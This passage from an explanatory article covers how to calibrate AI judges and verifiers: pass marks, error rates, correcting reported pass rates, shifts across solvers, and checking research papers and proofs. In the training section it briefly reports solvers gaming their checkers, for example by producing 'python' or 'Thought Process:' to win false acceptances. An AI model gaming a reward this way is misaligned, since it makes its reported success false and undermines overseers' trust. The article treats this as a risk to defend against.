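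The same rule requires at least 45 correct solutions to set any pass mark that meets a 5% limit, since 0.95⁴⁵ is just under 10%. With only 45, the mark must pass all of them. When correct solutions are rare, the team will probably have to collect them from problems that people have already solved. Those problems may be easier than the ones the team wants to screen, so the limit may not hold on the harder ones.

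### How many solutions an expert has to read

The benefit of a pass mark is that experts read fewer wrong solutions. Suppose there are *N* solutions and a share *p* of them are correct. Let FNR be the false rejection rate and TNR the share of wrong solutions that the check rejects. The experts then receive pN(1 − FNR) correct solutions and (1 − p)N(1 − TNR) wrong ones. Dividing the total by the number of correct ones gives the readings per correct solution kept:

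1 + (1 − p)(1 − TNR) / [p(1 − FNR)]

If 5% of the solutions are correct and 5% of those correct solutions are wrongly rejected, this simplifies to 1 + 20(1 − TNR). The last column uses a pool in which one solution in 200 is correct.

| Wrong solutions rejected | Readings, 5% correct | Readings, 0.5% correct |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 20 | 200 |
| 40% | 13 | 127 |
| 70% | 7 | 64 |
| 90% | 3 | 22 |

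The formula also helps in choosing the limit. Suppose 50 of 1,000 solutions are correct, and raising the false rejection limit from 5% to 10% raises the share of wrong solutions rejected from 70% to 80%. The experts then read 235 solutions instead of about 333, but the check rejects another 2.5 correct ones on average, or one for every 39 readings saved. That might be a good trade for routine exercises, but probably not for proofs of open problems.

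### Training needs a different mark

In training, no expert reads the solutions that pass, so every false acceptance rewards the solver for a wrong solution. The harm depends on whether the solver can learn to cause false acceptances.

If the judge's errors are random, the solver can still learn despite many of them. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models training with a noisy judge mathematically and tests the predictions on programming tasks. The outcome depends on Youden's J, the share of correct solutions accepted minus the share of wrong ones accepted. When J is positive, errors mostly slow learning. At zero the solver learns nothing, and below zero training makes the solver worse.

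The evidence is mixed on whether random false acceptances or random false rejections do more harm. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites results in which the solver scored 20.8 with no errors. At a J of 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances. But *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found that neither type of error was generally worse. The solver's best score was 0.878 with 50% false acceptance and 5% false rejection, and 0.896 with the two rates swapped. With 50% false acceptance and 15% false rejection, the order reversed, and the best score was 0.886, against 0.860 with the rates swapped. These differences are small, and nearly all come from single runs.

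False acceptances that the solver can trigger are much more dangerous. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the checker wrongly rewarded answers that contained the word "python", and the solver's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. In another, 94% of the solver's outputs ended up as the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as an answer. A labelled sample of ordinary solutions might contain no such outputs, so the false acceptance rate measured on it would not reflect this risk.

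For training, then, it makes sense to set the mark by a limit on false acceptance instead. The team should also test the judge on empty answers and stock phrases, and remeasure its errors on the solver's latest outputs as training proceeds. But the mark can be too strict, because common training methods compare several solutions to the same problem, and if the judge fails all of them, the solver learns nothing from that problem.

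### Correcting a reported pass rate

A benchmark usually needs the share of solutions that are correct, and calibration can help even if individual verdicts stay unreliable. Let *r* be the share of correct solutions the judge accepts and *f* the share of wrong ones. If the true share correct is *x*, the judge will report y = rx + f(1 − x), as in the first section. Solving for *x* gives

x = (y − f) / (r − f).

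The Rogan–Gladen estimator, first published in 1978 for medical screening tests, corrects an observed pass rate for the test's error rates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same estimator for model judges. Suppose a judge passes 60% of all solutions, and it accepts 90% of correct ones and 30% of wrong ones. The share of solutions that are actually correct is then (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) = 50%. Out of 100 solutions, the 50 correct ones would produce 45 passes and the 50 wrong ones would produce 15, which matches the observed 60.

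*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge with the same two rates. The judge overstates the scores of solvers whose true rate is below 75% and understates the scores of those above it.

The correction divides by r − f, which is J, so any error in the measured rates grows as the two acceptance rates approach each other. For *n* judged solutions, *m*₁ labelled correct ones and *m*₀ labelled wrong ones, the approximate 95% margin is

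1.96 × √[y(1 − y)/n + x²r(1 − r)/m₁ + (1 − x)²f(1 − f)/m₀] / (r − f).

The next table applies this to 1,000 judged solutions, with 100 labelled correct and 100 labelled wrong ones. The true rate is 50% in every row.

| Correct accepted | Wrong accepted | Reported pass rate | Margin on corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 50% | ±6 points |
| 90% | 30% | 60% | ±10 points |
| 90% | 60% | 75% | ±21 points |
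| 90% | 80% | 85% | ±54 points |

In the last row, the corrected rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the judge's verdicts are useless for this purpose.

Even the second row is worse than it looks, because the team could ignore the judge, have experts label 200 solutions drawn at random from the pool, and get a margin of ±7 points. Lee and colleagues' formula implies that when the true rate is 50%, a judge that is equally accurate on correct and wrong solutions must be right about 85% of the time to beat direct labelling, even if it grades an unlimited number of solutions. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on which chatbot answer is better, met their condition for beating direct labelling, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

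The number of labels needed depends on the judge and the true rate. Lee and colleagues mention about 200 labels for an interval less than 10 points wide, but in their example the judge's raw rate of 30% corrects to a true rate of zero, and the interval can't extend below zero. With the same judge and a true rate of 50%, you would need about 320 correct and 320 wrong labelled solutions for a margin of ±5 points, or about 80 of each for ±10.

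If nearly all solutions are wrong, most of the uncertainty in the corrected pass rate comes from *f*, so most of the labels should go to wrong solutions. The false rejection limit depends only on correct solutions, so the labels used to set it should go to those. A team that wants both a pass mark and a corrected pass rate should plan the labeling for each separately.

### When the calibration no longer holds

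Reusing old labels would save a lot of expert time, but it works only if the judge's acceptance rates for correct and wrong solutions don't change, and they often change with the solver. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models as both solvers and judges in *Variation in Verification*. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The weaker solver's mistakes were more obvious, such as contradicting itself, while strong solvers tended to build a consistent argument on an early error.

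A correction measured on a weaker solver can then be badly wrong for a stronger one. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of correct solutions from both solvers, and the stronger one is right half the time. The judge accepts 83% of the stronger solver's wrong solutions, so it will pass 89% of that solver's solutions overall (0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 83%). Correcting that figure with the weaker solver's rates, 95% for correct solutions and 32% for wrong ones, gives an estimated accuracy of (0.89 − 0.32)/(0.95 − 0.32), or about 90%, when the true accuracy is 50%.

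*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that shared calibration can reverse a comparison. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models with the same rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. Using separate rates for each model removed this false confidence, but the interval was very wide, from −64 to +53 points.

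A similar J for both solvers isn't enough to justify a shared correction. On the mathematics questions, Fiedler found no significant difference in J, and the two models were nearly tied, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind. Fiedler got the best results from PPI++, which starts with the share correct in a labelled sample of the solver's own work and adjusts it using the judge's verdicts on the other solutions. If the judge is poor, the adjustment shrinks towards zero, leaving roughly the estimate from the labels alone. However, the labelled sample must have about the same share of correct solutions as the full pool.

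Problem difficulty mainly affects how judges score correct solutions. Gupta and Joshi report that in experiments by Zhou and colleagues, false rejections rose from 0.6% of correct solutions on the easiest quarter of problems to 49.0% on the hardest. Judges often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so when their own answer is wrong, they reject a correct solution. A pass mark set on solved problems could therefore reject far more than 5% of correct solutions to open problems.

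Adding a critic also changes both rates. In the logic-puzzle experiment by Elasky and colleagues, debate almost eliminated one judge's false rejections, so a pass mark set for the judge alone would no longer have had the same error rates. Changing the critic's instructions or the objection check could shift the rates too.

A change in the base rate alone does less damage. If the judge still scores correct and wrong solutions as before, the pass mark and the Rogan–Gladen correction both remain valid. In simulations for *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), the correction's average bias stayed below 0.7 points when the base rate shifted. But the reliability table becomes wrong. For example, a certain score might mean an 80% chance of being correct in a pool where half the solutions are correct. In a pool where only 5% are correct, the same score would mean a chance of about 17%.

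### Does better grading lead to better choices?

In November 2025, Mahdavi and colleagues tested whether a judge with better precision and F1 is also better at choosing among several proofs. They had a model judge each proof several times and then pick the best of its own judgments. The table shows how well the model recognised correct proofs among 204 from recent competitions.

| Model | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
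|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Ordinary judgments | 46.3% | 99.2% | 0.63 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Best judgment | 54.5% | 91.2% | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-30B | Ordinary judgments | 22.1% | 100.0% | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-30B | Best judgment | 30.7% | 94.5% | 0.46 |

Precision and F1 rose for both models, but the method did not improve their choice among proofs. Mahdavi and colleagues suggest that it helps mainly when a judge gives a plain verdict and nobody can adjust the pass mark. Suppose two proofs of the same problem have rejection shares of 0.2 and 0.4, and only the first is correct. Lowering the mark from 0.5 to 0.3 fails the wrong proof and so improves precision, but a team choosing the lower score would have picked the first proof either way, because that choice depends only on the order of the scores.

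Training produced a similar gap. Reinforcement learning on expert-marked proofs raised Qwen3-30B's F1 from 0.37 to 0.69. On solutions with known final answers, half right and half wrong, its precision rose only from 60.4% to 62.6%, which was within the noise. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the model became better calibrated and learned to recognise poorly justified proofs, but did not get better at checking the mathematics. Surface features can predict marks fairly well. A tiny classifier trained on numerical summaries of the text marked 75.3% of the Open Proof Corpus test proofs correctly, well ahead of GPT-4.1.

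Averaging more judgments per proof, up to about 32, did help with choosing between proofs. With that many, a 0–7 scale had no consistent advantage over pass/fail. This differs from Ma and colleagues' result, probably because an average of 32 verdicts separates proofs that would tie on a single verdict. The evidence is thin, though. One of the two test sets had only 29 problems, so a single problem changed the result by 3.4 percentage points, and only 14 of the problems had any correct proof.

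Judging 256 proofs 32 times each takes 8,192 calls. Mahdavi and colleagues reduced this to about 750 by using pairwise comparisons to narrow the 256 proofs to 16, then judging only those 32 times each. On one olympiad problem that the solver could barely solve, this method chose a correct proof half the time, while a baseline without the extra computation never did.

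## Checking research work that has no answer key

Setting a pass mark takes dozens of solutions that experts have already graded. For a new theorem or an unpublished economics paper, the right verdict may be unknown. Experts can still read each objection and decide whether it is correct, which gives the critic's precision. They can't calculate its recall, because that depends on the faults nobody has found. If a critic raises 40 objections and experts confirm 30, its precision is 75%. Its recall is 100% if those 30 are the only faults, but about 9% if another 300 remain.

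This gap affects some of the results described earlier. The experts who confirmed OSVerify's findings in 11 preprints could not say what it had missed, and nobody knows which judge was right about the disputed proofs in the *VIVA LA VIDA* search.

A team can roughly estimate how many faults its critics missed by using the method ecologists use to estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping. Suppose two critics check the same paper separately and an expert confirms which of their objections are real. If the first critic finds A real faults, the second finds B, and C of these are on both lists, the estimated total is A × B / C. If A is 20, B is 15 and C is 10, the estimate is 30 faults. The critics have found 25 different faults between them, so about five remain. The formula assumes that the critics miss faults independently. Language models tend to miss the same ones, which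 makes the estimate too low, so a team should treat it as a minimum.

### Planted errors

Researchers who plant errors in a paper know what a checker should find, so they can measure its recall. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) did this in *Verifying the Verifiers* for policy evaluation, the branch of economics that estimates the effects of taxes, subsidies and laws. Their project, Autonomous Policy Evaluation (APE), had AI write 1,000 such papers between January and April 2026, too many for economists to review. To find out which models could check the papers, they wrote a list of error types, CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects), and built a benchmark on it.

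The first reasoning models found around 30% of the errors. About eighteen months later, by February 2026, the best models found about 83%, and in July OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The lowest cost of finding half the errors fell by a factor of about 90 within a year.

The 99% figure applies to papers with one error each. Recall fell when a paper contained several, and the models' stated confidence was too poorly calibrated to show which papers still needed a human reader. Real papers may be more like those with several errors. *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026) quotes a report in *The Economist* that an AI verifier found errors in all 1,000 APE papers, and at least one severe error in 842 of them.

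How many of those 842 papers really have a severe error depends on the verifier's false alarms. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision separately, with an expert ruling on the findings, but they used Codex 5.5, the recall leader when they chose it. The newer model's 99% recall therefore has no matching precision figure. The correction for pass rates from the previous section shows why this matters. Suppose the verifier flags 99% of the papers that have a severe error and a share *f* of those that don't. The true share with a severe error is then

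(0.842 − f) / (0.99 − f),

which is 83% if *f* is 10%, 70% if *f* is 50%, and 22% if *f* is 80%.

*The Economist* also had Refine, a company that checks research, review 100 papers that five leading economics journals had accepted in 2026. Several AI models raised 4,158 issues, about 42 per paper, and a person checked the serious ones. One paper in ten had a grave error. The magazine warns that the two exercises are not directly comparable, and the human check may explain part of the difference.

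Planted errors are probably easier to find than natural ones. If someone changes an estimate in a finished paper's table from 0.15 to 0.51, the abstract will still report an effect of 15 percentage points, and a checker can notice the mismatch without understanding the study. When a researcher makes a mistake during the analysis, the table, abstract and conclusion all reflect it, so there is no such mismatch to notice. Planted errors also come from a list of known types. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott say that CRED does not cover every possible error, so even perfect recall on it would not mean that a model finds every error.

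An experiment on economic theory had a similar result. According to the report that Cowen quotes, Alexis Akira Toda of Emory University found that AI made it easier to check a suspected flaw but could not yet reliably replace the person who spots it.

Errors found after publication make a more realistic test. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 unsolved mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them for errors within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that another 14 proofs needed repairs. A team could give a critic the original versions and see whether it finds the same faults. The sample would still over-represent errors that are fairly easy to spot, because readers caught these within days.

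### Confirming what the checker flags

Another approach is to run the checker on real papers and confirm what it reports. *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), a post by the mathematician Tim Gehrunger on the blog Proofs and Prompts, describes a MathArena study of 793 papers from the preprint server arXiv. GPT-6.1 Sol extracted each paper's main theorems and searched for explicit counterexamples. The team then verified each counterexample and classified it by severity, though Gehrunger does not say whether people or a model did the verifying.

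| Most serious finding | January 2025 to July 2026 (656 papers) | August and September 2026 (137 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Edge: the intended meaning is clear, but the literal statement has a gap | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor: an error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

The model found a counterexample in 64% of the earlier papers, but only 6% had a major error. A check that failed every paper with a valid counterexample would therefore have rejected about ten times as many papers as it should have.

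The 1.5% rate of major errors represents only two papers, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 5%, and the size of the fall is uncertain. Gehrunger thinks some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found, which would lower the rate. But he adds that a model may find it harder to spot errors in AI-written arguments, and over a quarter of arXiv papers in those two months acknowledged using AI. We can't tell from the number of flags whether the papers had fewer major errors or the checker missed more of them.

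A search for counterexamples to theorems also misses bad proofs of true ones, such as the divisibility proof.

Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, found a fault of this kind in his own work. He asked AI to check a few dozen published papers in his research areas. It flagged mistakes in five, and he confirmed all five himself. His own mistake was in a 2023 paper, where the proof of a theorem described some mathematical objects incorrectly, although the theorem still seems to hold. His co-author had noticed the same mistake a few months earlier. The AI also found counterexamples to published theorems.

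Five correct flags out of five is encouraging but weak evidence of high precision. If only 55% of such flags were real, all five would still be real about 5% of the time. Castillo-Ramirez also says he doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed in the papers it didn't flag. A team can roughly estimate this by having an expert read a random sample of the unflagged papers in full. This takes a lot of expert time, but it is the only direct check on false acceptances.

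Confirming flags is practical because it can be quick. Castillo-Ramirez says he can verify in a few minutes that a lemma fails for n = 2, whereas certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. OpenAI uses a formula for its code reviewer that shows how much this matters. A finding is worth reporting if

P(correct) × (cost saved) − (cost of checking) − P(incorrect) × (cost of a false alarm)

is above zero. Suppose a real error costs five hours if nobody catches it, and a false alarm wastes ten minutes on top of the time spent checking it. If the objection comes with a counterexample that takes five minutes to check, it is worth reporting even if it has only a 5% chance of being right. If it is a vague complaint that takes four hours to check, it needs a chance of about 81%.

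### Testing a solution by its consequences

Instead of looking for faults, a team can test whether a solution helps with other problems. Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, reason that a correct solution should contain a method that works on similar questions. They give a solver the hard problem, one candidate solution, and a related question whose answer they know. The solver tries the related question many times, and the candidate's score is

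U(candidate) = (correct attempts) / (all attempts),

averaged over the related questions.

In one example, the problem is to find a number that equals the count of "left cells" in a symmetry group called D₈. The right answer is 11,504. A wrong solution also reduces the problem to left cells, but confuses them with another kind of object and gets 170. A solver that copies this mistake on a related problem, finding the same number for the group E₇, will get that wrong too.

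The main test used 70 research-level problems written by mathematics faculty. Each problem had one or two related questions, one solution by an expert and nine by models. People had confirmed that four of the nine model solutions were correct and five were wrong. Four open models each scored the solutions in two ways, as an ordinary judge giving marks from 1 to 10 and as the solver in the new method. Both methods used 64 runs and similar numbers of tokens. The table shows how often the top-scoring solution was correct. It also shows the AUROC, which is the chance that a correct solution outscores a wrong one.

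| Model | Top choice correct: judge | Top choice correct: consequences | AUROC: judge | AUROC: consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 61.3% | 75.8% | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-235B | 62.6% | 73.4% | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 72.1% | 74.6% | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 67.2% | 76.3% | 0.71 | 0.80 |

The new method did better in every comparison, though with 70 problems the smallest gains could be chance. It was much better at recognising the experts' own solutions, which were often terse. The expert's solution scored higher than the average wrong one on 83% of problems with the new method, compared with only 49% with gpt-oss-120b as an ordinary judge.

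Son and colleagues also examined 112 wrong solutions that the judge had scored above average but the new method had scored below average. In 80 of them, the solver had skipped steps that a reader would need, and 77 contained incorrect reasoning. Because they chose cases where the new method had done better, we can learn little from the sample about the new method's own mistakes.

The method seems better suited to picking one solution than to screening. With Qwen3-235B, it gave above-average scores to few wrong solutions, but it also gave them to only 52% of the correct solutions written by models, while the judge gave them to 90%. A simple classifier that combined the two scores from Qwen3-235B was right 79.7% of the time, compared with 72.7% using the consequence score alone and 66.7% using the judge's score alone.

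The related questions must also be the right difficulty, because the solver will get very easy ones right and very hard ones wrong whatever it has read. On easier contest problems, gpt-oss-20b's top choice was correct 93.5% of the time when it acted as a judge and 85.6% of the time with the new method.

A related question can also miss a bad reason for a true conclusion, as in line 3 of the divisibility proof. If the question asks for the largest number that divides n⁵ − n for every odd n, a solver can use line 3's conclusion that (n−1)(n+1) is a multiple of 8 and still reach the correct answer, 240. A better question would ask for the largest power of 2 that divides n(n+4) for every even n. A solver that copies the reasoning in line 3 will say at least 8, but the answer is 4, since n = 2 gives 12. However, someone would have to suspect line 3 already to choose that question.

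Good related questions are also expensive. Son and colleagues paid authors about $600 for each problem with its related questions and solutions. Model-generated questions had some success, but that evidence is weaker because models had also labelled the solutions in that test.

### Would formal proofs make proof graders unnecessary?

Miranda (2026) argues in *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof* that benchmarks such as QEDBench measure a skill that will soon stop mattering. Lean checks a formal proof without relying on a model's judgment and gives the same result every time, whereas several model judges can make the same mistake. Miranda expects AI agents to be able to write the proof once they have a correct formal statement. A judge's remaining job is to decide whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, which Lean cannot check.

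If someone leaves the word "odd" out of the divisibility claim, the statement becomes false, because 2³ − 2 = 6, and Lean will never accept a proof of it. Writing 12 instead of 24 gives a weaker statement that is true and much easier to prove. The solver needs only a factor of 4 from line 3, and the product of any two even numbers has one. Lean would certify the proof even though it leaves out the only difficult part of the original problem.

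Mismatches between formal statements and the original problems are a practical concern. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a benchmark of 68 open problems in Lean. Epoch AI had AI translate 18 of the statements and warns that these may contain errors. In OpenAI's October release, 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, but as of 10 October nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems, according to Leech and colleagues.

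A critic could also help here by looking for a case that satisfies the formal statement but not the original, or the reverse. Such a case would show that the two statements differ, and an expert could check it quickly because a statement is usually far shorter than its proof, though it may depend on long definitions.

Miranda's argument is strong for mathematics that people formalise, but much research remains in ordinary prose. More than half of OpenAI's results had no complete Lean proof when they came out, even though the company had good reason to provide one. Castillo-Ramirez considers formalising every paper slow and expensive, and thinks a certificate is usually more than readers need.

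Formalising a proof is quickly becoming less work, however. In July 2026, *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, a post on the formal mathematics blog Xena, described how Boris Alexeev of OpenAI had steered ChatGPT to a complete formal proof of a recent counterexample to an Erdős conjecture. He finished about a month after the counterexample appeared. The post's author had been working on formalising class field theory, a part of number theory, and after a year his group had nearly finished one of its two main cases. The other had seemed "like a fantasy" in 2025. Teams that grade mathematical proofs should therefore reconsider formalisation regularly, since even a year-old estimate of the work involved is probably too high.

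Outside mathematics, a program can often check the calculations but not the whole argument. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) had a model rerun the published data and code behind articles in five economics journals. Across 4,452 sets of files, it flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices. A discrepancy may not affect the conclusion or be the author's fault. In another study that Cowen's source describes, AI rebuilt the analyses of 48 social-science papers from the raw data and a description of the method. Where its results differed from the published ones, the error was in the AI's work about as often as in the original.

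Rerunning an analysis perfectly does not test the assumptions behind it, which are the hardest part to check. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott imagine a paper that runs a standard regression on US Census Bureau data and reports that a policy raised some outcome by 15 percentage points. A program can download the data and repeat the regression, but the result measures the policy's effect only if places with and without the policy would otherwise have followed the same trend. Lean could prove that the conclusion follows from that assumption, but a judge would still have to decide whether the assumption is believable, using evidence such as the trends before the policy began.
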